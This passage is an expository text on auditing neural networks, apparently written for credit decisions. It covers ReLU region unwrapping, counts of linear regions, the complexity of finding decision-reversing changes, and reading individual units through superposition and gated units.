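2. Join clusters with similar weights and biases, but only if their regions are near each other.
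3. Add any cluster that is still small, for example one with fewer than 30 cases, to the nearest large one.
4. Fit a new model to the cases in each remaining cluster, usually with a penalty on large weights if there are many inputs.

They repeated the experiment 100 times. On the credit data, the merged models had an average AUC of 0.805 on new applicants, against 0.800 for the network, and an average of only 1.6 clusters remained. In the run they show in detail, there was just one. They conclude that a deep network was too complicated for these data and that logistic regression was enough. Merging worked less well on the circles, where the boundary has to bend. It left about nine models, and the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

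The refitted models are also different from the original network, so an auditor who reads them is auditing a replacement. This is fine if the lender is willing to use the replacement.

In their last example, Sudjianto and colleagues predict defaults on home loans from 55 inputs. They drew a sample in which half the loans had defaulted and trained a network with two hidden layers of five units each. The network had 62 regions, 14 of which contained only one loan or only one outcome. Merging reduced the regions to three and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest covered 85% of the loans, and its main inputs were the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. In a region where 90% of the loans had defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the safest region, it mattered whether the loan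 dated from before or after the financial crisis. A longer prediction horizon lowered the estimated risk for the weak borrowers and raised it for the strong ones, which the researchers say agrees with credit theory. A credit officer could check claims like these just as they could check the weights of a single unit, but there would be three sets of weights to check, one for each region.

### OpenBox and paths

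Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) had published the same decomposition two years earlier, under the name OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. They also explain why a case belongs to its region. Each side of the region is part of some hidden unit's boundary and corresponds to an inequality in the original inputs. They report the weights in these inequalities, leaving out any inequality that the others already imply. An applicant could then learn both the formula behind a decision and the conditions under which it applies.

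Chu and colleagues' networks had far fewer regions than the credit network. One task was to tell coats from pullovers in small photographs, using networks with ten hidden units. The 8,000 training images produced 23 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. They then trained the network again, constraining its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. A single region now held 98% of the training images, so an auditor could read most of the network's behaviour from one formula. The region's weights clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Accuracy on new images hardly changed, at 86.7% against 86.8%, whereas the same constraint cut the accuracy of a logistic regression from 83.9% to 69.8%.

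Chu and colleagues also checked whether similar cases get similar explanations. For about half of 600 test images, the explanation was identical to that of the most similar image, because both were in the same region. LIME, which fits a separate model for each case, was less consistent. But OpenBox is this consistent only when many cases share a region, and in the credit network almost no two applicants shared one.

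Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, object that a local linear model can mix conflicting messages. In their example, A = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), and the output is

y = ReLU(A − B + 2) − 1,

where a positive y means "yes". At the input (1, 4) every unit is on, y is 3, and the local linear model is y = 5 − 2x₁. The input x₂ has dropped out because it raises A and B equally, and B counts against A. Lim and colleagues prefer to follow a path, a connected subset of the active units, and to keep the units that most favour the predicted class. Here that leaves the path through A, which contributes x₂ − x₁, so x₂ now counts in favour of "yes".

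If we raise x₂ from 4 to 5, however, y stays at 3, as the local linear model predicts. The path shows that x₂ has two opposite effects on the output, which don't appear in the single formula. But an auditor who used the path to predict the effect of changing x₂ would be wrong.

The pathwise method did well in tests on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The researchers ranked an image's pixels by importance, added them in that order, and measured how quickly the classifier's performance recovered. The pathwise ranking scored 0.936, while a ranking by the plain gradient, which for a ReLU network is the same as the unwrapped weights, scored 0.822. When the researchers removed pixels instead, so that a lower score was better, the pathwise ranking scored 0.179 and the gradient ranking 0.255, but two other methods did slightly better, at 0.168 and 0.176. This probably isn't a fair test of unwrapping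 as a description, because adding or removing many pixels takes an image through many regions, and the weights are exact in only one of them.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to networks that work on graphs. If a network multiplies the outputs of two layers together, the formula in each region is no longer linear. It contains products of inputs, so an input's effect on the log-odds can vary within a region.

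### How many regions a network has

Mathematicians had been counting regions for another purpose, which was to explain why depth helps. With one hidden layer of n ReLU units and d inputs, the most regions possible is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Four units and two inputs give 11, the number in the top quarter of the small network. Deeper networks can have many more. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Two ReLU units can compute |x|, which folds the number line at 0 so that x and −x land on the same point. If the next layer puts a boundary at |x| = 1, it appears at both 1 and −1 in the original input. A second fold makes four copies and a third makes eight.

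For L layers of n units each, where n is a multiple of d, their construction reaches

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + … + C(n,d)]

regions. Three layers of 32 units with two inputs can therefore have more than 34 million regions. The same 96 units in a single layer can have at most 4,657.

Networks in practice have far fewer regions than this. For networks with random weights, as at the start of training, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average density of regions that depends on the number of units and inputs but not on the depth. For N units and two inputs, their analysis suggests about N²/2 regions in total, or 4,608 for 96 units. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), showed that the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units.

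Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a unit adds many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero repeatedly as the input changes, turning the unit on and off. This requires slopes that are either very steep or carefully coordinated. Random weights rarely produce such slopes, and training doesn't seem to either. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions grew somewhat but stayed within a small multiple of 4,608. They have no proof for trained networks, since training could in principle make the slopes much steeper.

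Later estimates agree with these results. In *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025), networks with 128 units per layer had about 4,400 regions with two layers and 7,060 with four, while the theoretical upper bound rose from 66 million to 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Exact counts are available only for small networks, such as the digit classifiers with 22 hidden units in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that counting regions is computationally hard.

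The newest bounds fix the number of parameters instead of the number of units. According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), a ReLU network with d inputs, T hidden layers and at most P weights and biases has at most a constant times P^(d⌈T/2⌉) regions, where ⌈T/2⌉ means T/2 rounded up. The exponent grows only with every second layer because each unit in one layer needs a weight to each unit in the next, so fixing P limits the product of the two layers' widths.

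Even "surprisingly few" regions can be far too many for an auditor. The counts of a few thousand are for networks with two inputs, and the number of regions rises steeply as inputs are added. The credit network had 35 inputs and 160 hidden units. If those units were in one layer, with their boundaries in general position, they would make more than 10³⁵ regions. Hanin and Rolnick's analysis suggests that a deep network with random weights should have roughly as many. With so many regions and only 7,900 applicants, it isn't surprising that nearly every applicant had a region to themselves. Fewer units make fewer regions, which is one reason the home-loan network, with ten units, had only 62 regions to merge.

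### Sigmoid units and the gradient

Networks of logistic or tanh units have no exact regions, because their curves are never perfectly straight. Chu and colleagues left them to future work. The closest substitute for a local linear model is the gradient, the list of slopes of the network's log-odds with respect to each input. For a ReLU network the gradient is the local model's list of weights. For two hidden layers of logistic units it has almost the same formula,

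g = vS₂W₂S₁W₁,

but the diagonal entries of S₁ and S₂ are the units' slopes, h(1 − h), in place of the ones and zeros in the masks. Every unit is partly on, with a slope somewhere between 0 and 0.25.

If an input changes by a small amount δ, the log-odds change by approximately g·δ. In a ReLU network, the auditor can calculate how far this formula holds, because the region where it applies has edges. A sigmoid network has no such edges, and the approximation gets gradually worse as δ grows.

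The unit with z = 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 15 shows how misleading the gradient can be. At the input (0, 0), z is −5 and both slopes are 2.5. If we raise both inputs together, the gradient predicts that z will reach zero when they equal 1, which is close to the true value of 1.10. If we raise only x₁, the gradient predicts a crossing at x₁ = 2. But z is still −1.19 there, and it never reaches zero however large x₁ becomes, because h₁ can't exceed 1. An auditor who told a borrower to raise x₁ to 2 would have given useless advice. Finding a change that does reverse a decision takes a search beyond the gradient, and guaranteeing that it is the smallest such change can take a great deal of computation.

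### Pockets and holes

A sigmoid network has no regions to count, but we can still measure how complicated its boundary is. In *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, Bianchini and Scarselli (2014) do this using the shape of the set of inputs that get a "yes". With two inputs, they add the number of separate pieces in the set to the number of holes. A set shaped like the letter I scores 1. A letter B has one piece and two holes, so it scores 3, and the two letters side by side score 4. With more inputs, the total also includes higher-dimensional holes. A single sigmoid unit always scores 1, because everything on one side of a flat boundary is one piece without holes.

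For one hidden layer of h arctangent units with n inputs, Bianchini and Scarselli prove that the total grows no faster than (n + h)^(n+2). The arctangent is a squashing function shaped much like tanh, but they could not prove a similar limit for tanh or the logistic function, and they say that doing so may require progress on unsolved problems in topology. They also prove that, for any squashing function, some deep network with l hidden layers of two units each has a total of at least 2^(l−1).

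The difference is large even with one input, where the total is the number of separate intervals that get a "yes". Twenty arctangent units can produce at most 20 intervals in one layer, but at least 512 when arranged in ten layers of two. *On the complexity of shallow and deep neural network classifiers* (2014), a shorter paper on the same work, gives much the same explanation as the paper-folding argument. If a layer maps several separate areas of the input space onto the same outputs, any pattern the later layers produce from those outputs appears in each area. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar exponential gap in the number of separate pieces for ReLU networks.

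These results hold for some choice of weights, and a trained network may have a much simpler boundary. There is some evidence that depth also matters for ordinary weights. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) examined ReLU networks with random weights, 50 for each architecture. The boundaries of shallow networks had about the same number of pieces and holes regardless of width. The boundaries of deeper networks varied more, and many more of their separate pieces extended to infinity. So depth can change the shape of the boundary even if it doesn't change the average number of regions.

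Unlike the lender's single unit, a deep network may reject a separate group of borrowers far from the others it rejects. Checking applicants along one stretch of the boundary won't reveal that group, no matter how many are checked.

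## Finding what would change a decision

A refused borrower may ask what would have led to a different answer. Finding an exact answer takes a search through possible inputs, which is far longer for some models than for others. An auditor may need to answer three questions of this kind:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision?
- Which few inputs are enough to fix the decision, whatever the others are?
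- What share of all possible cases would the model accept?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are to answer for single units, decision trees and ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs. They propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of computational problems when asked about the first kind.

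### One unit by hand

Suppose the lender approves a loan when this score is at least 0:

z = 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ + x₄ − 4.

The inputs record whether the applicant owns a home, has a steady job, has missed a payment to this lender, and is an existing customer. A new customer with a home, a job and no missed payment has the inputs (1,1,0,0) and a score of 4, so the lender approves the loan.

| Input | Value now | Effect on the score of switching it |
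|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 1 | −5 |
| Steady job | 1 | −3 |
| Missed payment | 0 | −2 |
| Existing customer | 0 | +1 |

To find the smallest change that reverses the approval, the auditor switches inputs in order of how much each lowers the score, largest drop first, until the score is negative. Here one switch is enough, since the score without the home is −1. The method always works for a single unit because the effects add up, so no set of k switches can lower the score more than the k with the largest drops. A computer can sort a thousand inputs almost instantly.

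The same list gives a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. The approval survives any drop of up to 4 points. If only the home is fixed, losing the job and missing a payment can together take off 5, which is too much. If the home and the job are both fixed, the score can drop by at most 2, so the lender approves every homeowner with a steady job. Owning a home and having no missed payment is also enough, because losing the job takes off only 3. An auditor who gives the applicant one of these pairs as "the reason" has chosen between two equally short explanations.

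The smallest change may not be the best advice either. An applicant with a job but no home has a score of −1. The sorted list puts buying a home first, but becoming a customer also raises the score to 0 and may be easier. If the auditor assigns each change a difficulty and looks for the combination with the lowest total, sorting no longer works. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast method that handles all possible weights.

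For the third question, we can list all 16 combinations of inputs. The unit accepts 8 of them, including 7 of the 8 with a home. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, but if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scorecard, the auditor can count the accepted combinations without listing them all. The auditor adds the inputs one at a time and records how many combinations give each total. With weights between −5 and 5 there are at most 151 different totals, so about 4,500 additions are enough. With long decimal weights, nearly every combination may have its own total, which would make the table about as long as the full list of combinations.

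### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the problem's size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Whether switching three inputs or fewer can reverse a network's decision is a problem in NP, because a computer can check any proposed set of inputs by switching them and running the network.

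An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, so a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. For a problem in the class coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample that makes the answer "no". For a problem in Σ₂ ("sigma-two"), even checking a proposed solution may require solving a coNP problem. The class #P ("sharp-P") contains problems of counting solutions.

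The first four rows of this table give the results of Barceló and colleagues. The last two come from Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), who asked in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* which inputs determine the decision for every applicant at once.

| Question | Decision tree | One unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses a decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs fix this decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
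| Smallest set that fixes this decision | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| Number of cases accepted | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Do these inputs settle every decision? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set that settles every decision | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A single unit does better than a network on the first three questions, which supports its reputation for being easier to interpret. The table gives no overall ranking of units and decision trees, because each is easier for some questions.

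### How a network can hide a puzzle

Networks are harder because ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND. Combining these two gives OR, so a network can represent any logical formula, including one that encodes a difficult puzzle.

Suppose a town wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. This is the NP-complete problem Vertex Cover. We can build a network with one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera, and one hidden unit per street. For a street between junctions u and v, the hidden unit is

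h = ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v),

which is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The output unit accepts a plan if 0.5 minus the sum of the hidden outputs is at least 0, so it accepts only plans that cover every street. A plan with no cameras is refused, and the smallest change that gets it accepted is the smallest set of cameras that does the job. A fast way to find the smallest change in every network would therefore solve Vertex Cover, and with it every problem in NP. Barceló and colleagues prove their result by this route, using a general recipe for turning formulas into networks. For this puzzle, one hidden layer is enough.

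Every unit in the camera network is readable. Each hidden unit has a flat boundary in inputs with known meanings, and we can even label it "this street has no camera". The difficulty comes entirely from how the units' conditions interact, since one camera can cover several streets. An auditor who has read every unit may therefore still be unable to say what would change the network's decision.

However, the classification describes the worst case, and a network trained on loans may contain nothing like the camera puzzle. The credit-line network that Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped behaved much like one logistic regression, and the smallest change in such a network may be easy to find. Changes to a few inputs are also easy to search for in any network. With 50 inputs, a computer can try all 50 single switches, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, but there are about 10 billion combinations of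 ten switches.

Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation, and they don't claim that complexity is the definitive measure of interpretability. By their measure, a single unit is easy to interpret even when it has too many inputs to be transparent in Lipton's sense.

### Questions that are hard even for one unit

Counting accepted cases is #P-complete for a single unit. Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method can still approximate a unit's count to within any chosen percentage, but that no such method exists for networks under standard assumptions.

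This matters less for an auditor than it may seem, because a random sample of 10,000 cases estimates the share that any model accepts to within about one percentage point, at 95% confidence. But sampling can't rule out a small pocket of strange decisions. If a network accepts one case in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain none of them. The share also weights all combinations of inputs equally, although they aren't equally likely among real applicants.

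Another hard question is whether an input can ever affect a decision. An auditor would ask this about a protected characteristic such as gender. If the lender in the example becomes stricter and changes the bias from −4 to −5, being an existing customer still has a weight of 1, but it can change a decision only when the other three inputs contribute exactly 4 points. Their possible totals are −2, 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, so being an existing customer never changes a decision, even though it affects every score.

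With many inputs, the auditor must check whether any combination of weights adds up to a total in a narrow range. This is close to the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use to prove that the question is coNP-complete for one unit. When the weights are small whole numbers, the auditor can answer it quickly using the table of totals.

They also prove that every model whose decisions vary has exactly one minimal set of inputs that determines all its decisions, made up of the inputs that can change the outcome for at least one applicant. A single decision, however, can have many equally short explanations. For example, if a unit has 20 inputs with equal weights, all switched on, and accepts whenever at least ten are on, there are 184,756 equally short explanations of the acceptance.

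This uniqueness simplifies the search. For a network, finding the smallest set that settles every decision is coNP-complete, while finding the smallest set for one decision is Σ₂-complete. Hidden layers therefore make a single decision harder to explain, but they don't put these questions about the whole model in a harder complexity class than they are in for one unit.

### Which cases are possible

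All these answers depend on which combinations of inputs we allow. In the lender's example, only existing customers can have missed a payment to this lender. If we leave out the combinations that break this rule, owning a home is enough by itself for acceptance. The worst remaining case is a homeowner with no job and a missed payment, who must be a customer and so scores 5 − 2 + 1 − 4 = 0. The smallest sufficient set shrinks from two inputs to one, and the share of cases accepted rises from 8 in 16 to 7 in 12.

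A single rule like this is easy to apply, but realistic applicants differ from unrealistic ones in many ways that nobody has written down. A common solution is to train a second model to recognise realistic inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, prove that explaining the first model's decisions then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second model. If a neural network filters the inputs to a decision tree, even finding a set from which no input can be dropped becomes NP-hard, although it takes polynomial time for the tree alone. A lender that filters applicants with a neural network could likewise lose much of the advantage of using a readable unit.

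### Exact answers in practice

Programs called neural network verifiers can answer some of these questions exactly. A verifier takes a network and a range of inputs, and tries either to prove that every input in the range gets the same decision or to find one that gets a different decision. It may run out of time before doing either.

One common approach is to calculate the lowest and highest values that each hidden unit's pre-activation could take within the range. If a ReLU's pre-activation is always positive or always negative, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. It then splits the problem into cases according to whether each remaining unit is on or off. If only 12 hidden units can switch within the range, there are at most 4,096 cases, each with its own local linear model. A question about small changes to one applicant is therefore usually much easier to answer than a question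 about all applicants, for whom most units may switch.

To find the smallest change that reverses the decision, the auditor can use the verifier to check whether changing at most k inputs is enough, halving the range of possible k each time. With 50 inputs this takes about six checks, though each may be slow.

To find a set of inputs that guarantees a decision, the auditor starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time, keeping an input released if the verifier confirms that the decision can't change. This takes one query per input, but the result depends on the order. For a unit with weights 4, 2 and 2, a bias of −4 and all inputs on, releasing the first input first leaves the other two as the explanation, although the first input alone would have been enough. Bassan and colleagues consider finding the smallest set infeasible for networks even with a verifier, because it may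 take exponentially many queries. If the set must settle every decision rather than just one, the same procedure finds the smallest set in any order.

### Does depth make it harder?

The classes in the table are the same for shallow and deep networks, because a few layers are enough to make each question as hard as any in its class. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which measures separately how the work grows with the size of the network and with the number of changes, k.

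In the camera puzzle, any uncovered street needs a camera at one of its two ends, so we can try each end and repeat. With ten cameras, this leads to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, however large the town is. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if all the explosive growth can be confined to k in this way. Researchers believe many other problems are not FPT and sort them into levels of increasing difficulty.

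Barceló and colleagues use a series of levels called the W(Maj) hierarchy, which is based on circuits of majority gates. A majority gate is on when more than half of its inputs are on. The problem is to decide whether switching on exactly k inputs can turn on the circuit's output. At level t, each path through the circuit has at most t gates with many inputs. Two ReLU units can imitate a majority gate. For example, if three inputs add up to s, then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is 1 when s is 2 or 3 and 0 otherwise. A deeper network can therefore imitate a deeper circuit.

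They prove that finding the smallest change in a network with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The problem is therefore no harder than level 10 for 6 layers (t = 1) and at least as hard as level 11 for 36 layers (t = 11). If level 11 is harder than level 10, finding the smallest change is harder for 36 layers than for 6.

The theorem assumes that the weights don't have too many digits for the size of the network, which seems a mild restriction. More importantly, it assumes that the levels differ, which nobody has proved. Even under these assumptions, it doesn't show that a network with 7 layers is harder than one with 6, and like the other results it concerns the worst case.

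### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some claims about hard problems are stronger than NP-completeness and give a minimum running time. Many of these assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, the time needed to decide whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true (3-SAT) grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero.

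In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. Per variable, it is about 14% smaller for a trillion variables than for a thousand. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted ETH, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

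An auditor should now disregard any ETH-based claim that answering a question about a network requires exponential time. The camera puzzle is an example, since *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among the problems that the refutation of ETH makes solvable in subexponential time. This doesn't give a faster method for every network, because the camera networks are only one kind.

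The results in the table don't depend on ETH. The new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP, and the NP-complete questions remain NP-complete. Running times close to exponential may still be necessary. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to an older, weaker hypothesis that remains plausible. It rules out, for example, solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99), and researchers can still use it to derive lower bounds for other problems.

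The depth theorem doesn't assume ETH either, but the refutation weakens the case for a related assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. W[1] is the lowest level above FPT in the better-known W hierarchy. If the two were equal, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm, so believing ETH was a reason to believe that they differ. That reason is gone, although the new algorithm doesn't show that they are equal. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still uses the assumption to recover some of the bounds that had rested on ETH. The argument from ETH concerned only the bottom of the hierarchy. Comparing 6 layers with 36 requires levels 10 and 11 of W(Maj) to differ, which is as unproven as it was before October 2026.

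## Working out what a unit deep in a network responds to

An auditor can find out what would reverse a decision without learning how the network reached it. Learning how requires knowing what the hidden units respond to, and deep in a network that can't be read from the weights alone. In the credit-line network that Sudjianto and colleagues analyzed, a unit in the fourth hidden layer has 40 incoming weights, each attached to a third-layer unit that doesn't correspond to any column in the lender's records. A weight of 0.7 on third-layer unit 17 means little until the auditor knows what unit 17 responds to, which depends in turn on 40 second-layer units.

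Unwrapping avoids the unnamed units, but in that network it gave almost every applicant a separate formula. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides reading a network into two steps, neither of them easy. The first is to understand all the units correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them.

### Experiments on a single unit

Since the auditor can't start from the weights, the first step has to rely on experiments:

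1. Run many inputs through the network and collect those that excite the unit most.
2. Write a short description of what these inputs have in common.
3. Use the description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new inputs, and compare the predictions with its actual output.
4. Ablate the unit, which means setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how the network's output changes.

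The new inputs in the third step should include some that, according to the description, will not activate the unit. Otherwise a unit that responds to both cats and cars could be mistaken for a cat detector. The fourth step is necessary because a unit can respond reliably to something that the later layers don't use. Replacing the unit's output with its average is often better than replacing it with zero. If the output is usually near 5, a zero may put the later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage could then come from the unusual value rather than the missing information.

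In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each seemed to respond to curves of one orientation. The researchers generated images from scratch to excite the units, and the images showed curves. They drew artificial curves, and the units responded only near the expected orientation. When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond. They also built a replacement for the units, setting all its weights by hand using only their understanding of the originals, and it behaved much like them. They concluded that anything else that excites these units must be rare or have a weaker effect.

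### A car detector with readable weights

Once we know what the units in one layer respond to, the weights into the next layer can become readable again. A unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. The network applies this unit at many positions in the image, so its connection to each unit in the previous layer is a small grid of weights, one for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues had already identified units for windows and wheels in that previous layer. The car unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

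An auditor can now treat the car unit much like the lender's single unit. Its inputs have known meanings, and its weights lead to testable predictions, such as that an upside-down car should excite it less. Editing the weights should also have predictable effects.

This reading depends on the names given to the earlier units, so a mistake about the wheel unit would carry over to the car unit. It also leaves out part of the calculation. Even for the curve units, which they studied most closely, the researchers didn't understand the role of many small weights.

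The next layer is harder to read because it has no unit that responds only to cars. Instead, the network spreads the car signal over several units that seem to respond mainly to dogs.

### Several meanings in one unit

A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared a visual feature, but images generated to excite the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read them separately.

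One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here means a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that squeeze a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then try to recover it:

h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Suppose there are three features (cat, car and boat), each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and only two hidden units. For simplicity, the hidden units in this model pass on their weighted sums unchanged. One solution places the features at equal angles around a circle, like the corners of a triangle:

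h₁ = cat − 0.5 × car − 0.5 × boat,

h₂ = 0.87 × car − 0.87 × boat.

With b = 0, the network recovers the features as follows:

| Present in the image | h₁, h₂ | Cat, car, boat before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Boat | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
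| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference from the outputs for the other two. When two features occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel completely. Neither hidden unit responds to just one feature. The first responds to all three, and the second responds to cars and boats with opposite signs.

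Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in 0.7% of images. If the network instead had one unit for cats, one for cars and none for boats, it would be wrong in 5% of images. If each feature were present in half of all images, both arrangements would be wrong half the time.

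Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks to store five features in two hidden units. When features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers say it's very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. Still, superposition would explain why a network with a pure car unit might mix cars with dogs one layer later. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, sharing units causes little interference.

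Superposition also affects the weights between features. In the triangle, the combined weight from the car feature to the recovered cat feature is −0.5, although a car in the image is no evidence about cats in this example. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call such values interference weights and warn that they remain even when someone has identified every feature correctly. They trained the same small network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 units, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights wouldn't remove them. They describe these results as very preliminary.

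### Gated units

Units in current language models have a further complication. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and layers of hidden units, which process each word's position separately. Each hidden unit is gated, which means that it takes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them:

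g = w_gate·x, u = w_up·x,

a = s(g) × u.

In Llama and Qwen, s(g) is g × σ(g). It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative. Gemma uses a similar curve.

A gated unit lacks the flat boundary and constant effects of a single sigmoid unit. Raising u by 1 adds 2.86 to the output when g is 3 but subtracts 0.14 when g is −3. The output is zero wherever g or u is zero, so the boundary at zero consists of two flat surfaces that usually cross, while the boundary at any other threshold is curved.

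One gated unit can even compute XOR, which no single sigmoid unit can. With a bias added to each sum, let

g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,

u = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂.

The output is −0.28 when both inputs are 0, 0.16 when exactly one is 1, and −0.61 when both are 1, so it is positive only when XOR is 1. The sigmoid network for XOR needed a separate hidden unit for each of the lines g = 0 and u = 0.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a partial way back to a single direction. They found that strong outputs mostly occur when g is positive, with u about equally often positive or negative. For large g, the slope of the output with respect to the inputs is approximately

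u × w_gate + g × w_up.

When g and u are about the same size, this points along w_up + w_gate if u is positive and along w_up − w_gate if u is negative. The researchers therefore treat each gated unit as two units, one for positive outputs and one for negative ones, and describe each separately.

The single direction helps find what excites a unit most, but it doesn't determine the output. Suppose g + u is 6. The output is 8.6 if both are 3, 5.0 if g is 5 and u is 1, and 0 if g is 6 and u is 0. An auditor who wants to predict the response to a particular input still has to calculate both g and u.

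### How much a description captures

Researchers were describing individual units long before gated units became common. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that networks spread a concept over several units back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. They also report that, around 2015, researchers inspected the units of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

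Later methods automated the descriptions. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit responds most strongly with regions that people have labelled with concepts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the units in another language model. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), GPT-4 wrote each description from the five text excerpts that activated the unit most, then used the description to predict the unit's activations on five to ten new excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng object to using one model for both tasks, because the same error may affect both the description and the predictions and so raise the score.

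The strongest examples can also mislead an auditor when they all come from one collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reported that a unit in BERT, an early language model, could seem to encode one simple concept based on its top sentences from one collection, and a different concept based on its top sentences from another. This happened partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

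Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's total effect comes from the images that excite it most. They ablated the units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each image in a standard test set. The top 15 images, the only ones used in one popular method, accounted for 0.26% of the effect on average. The top 2% of images accounted for 10%, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

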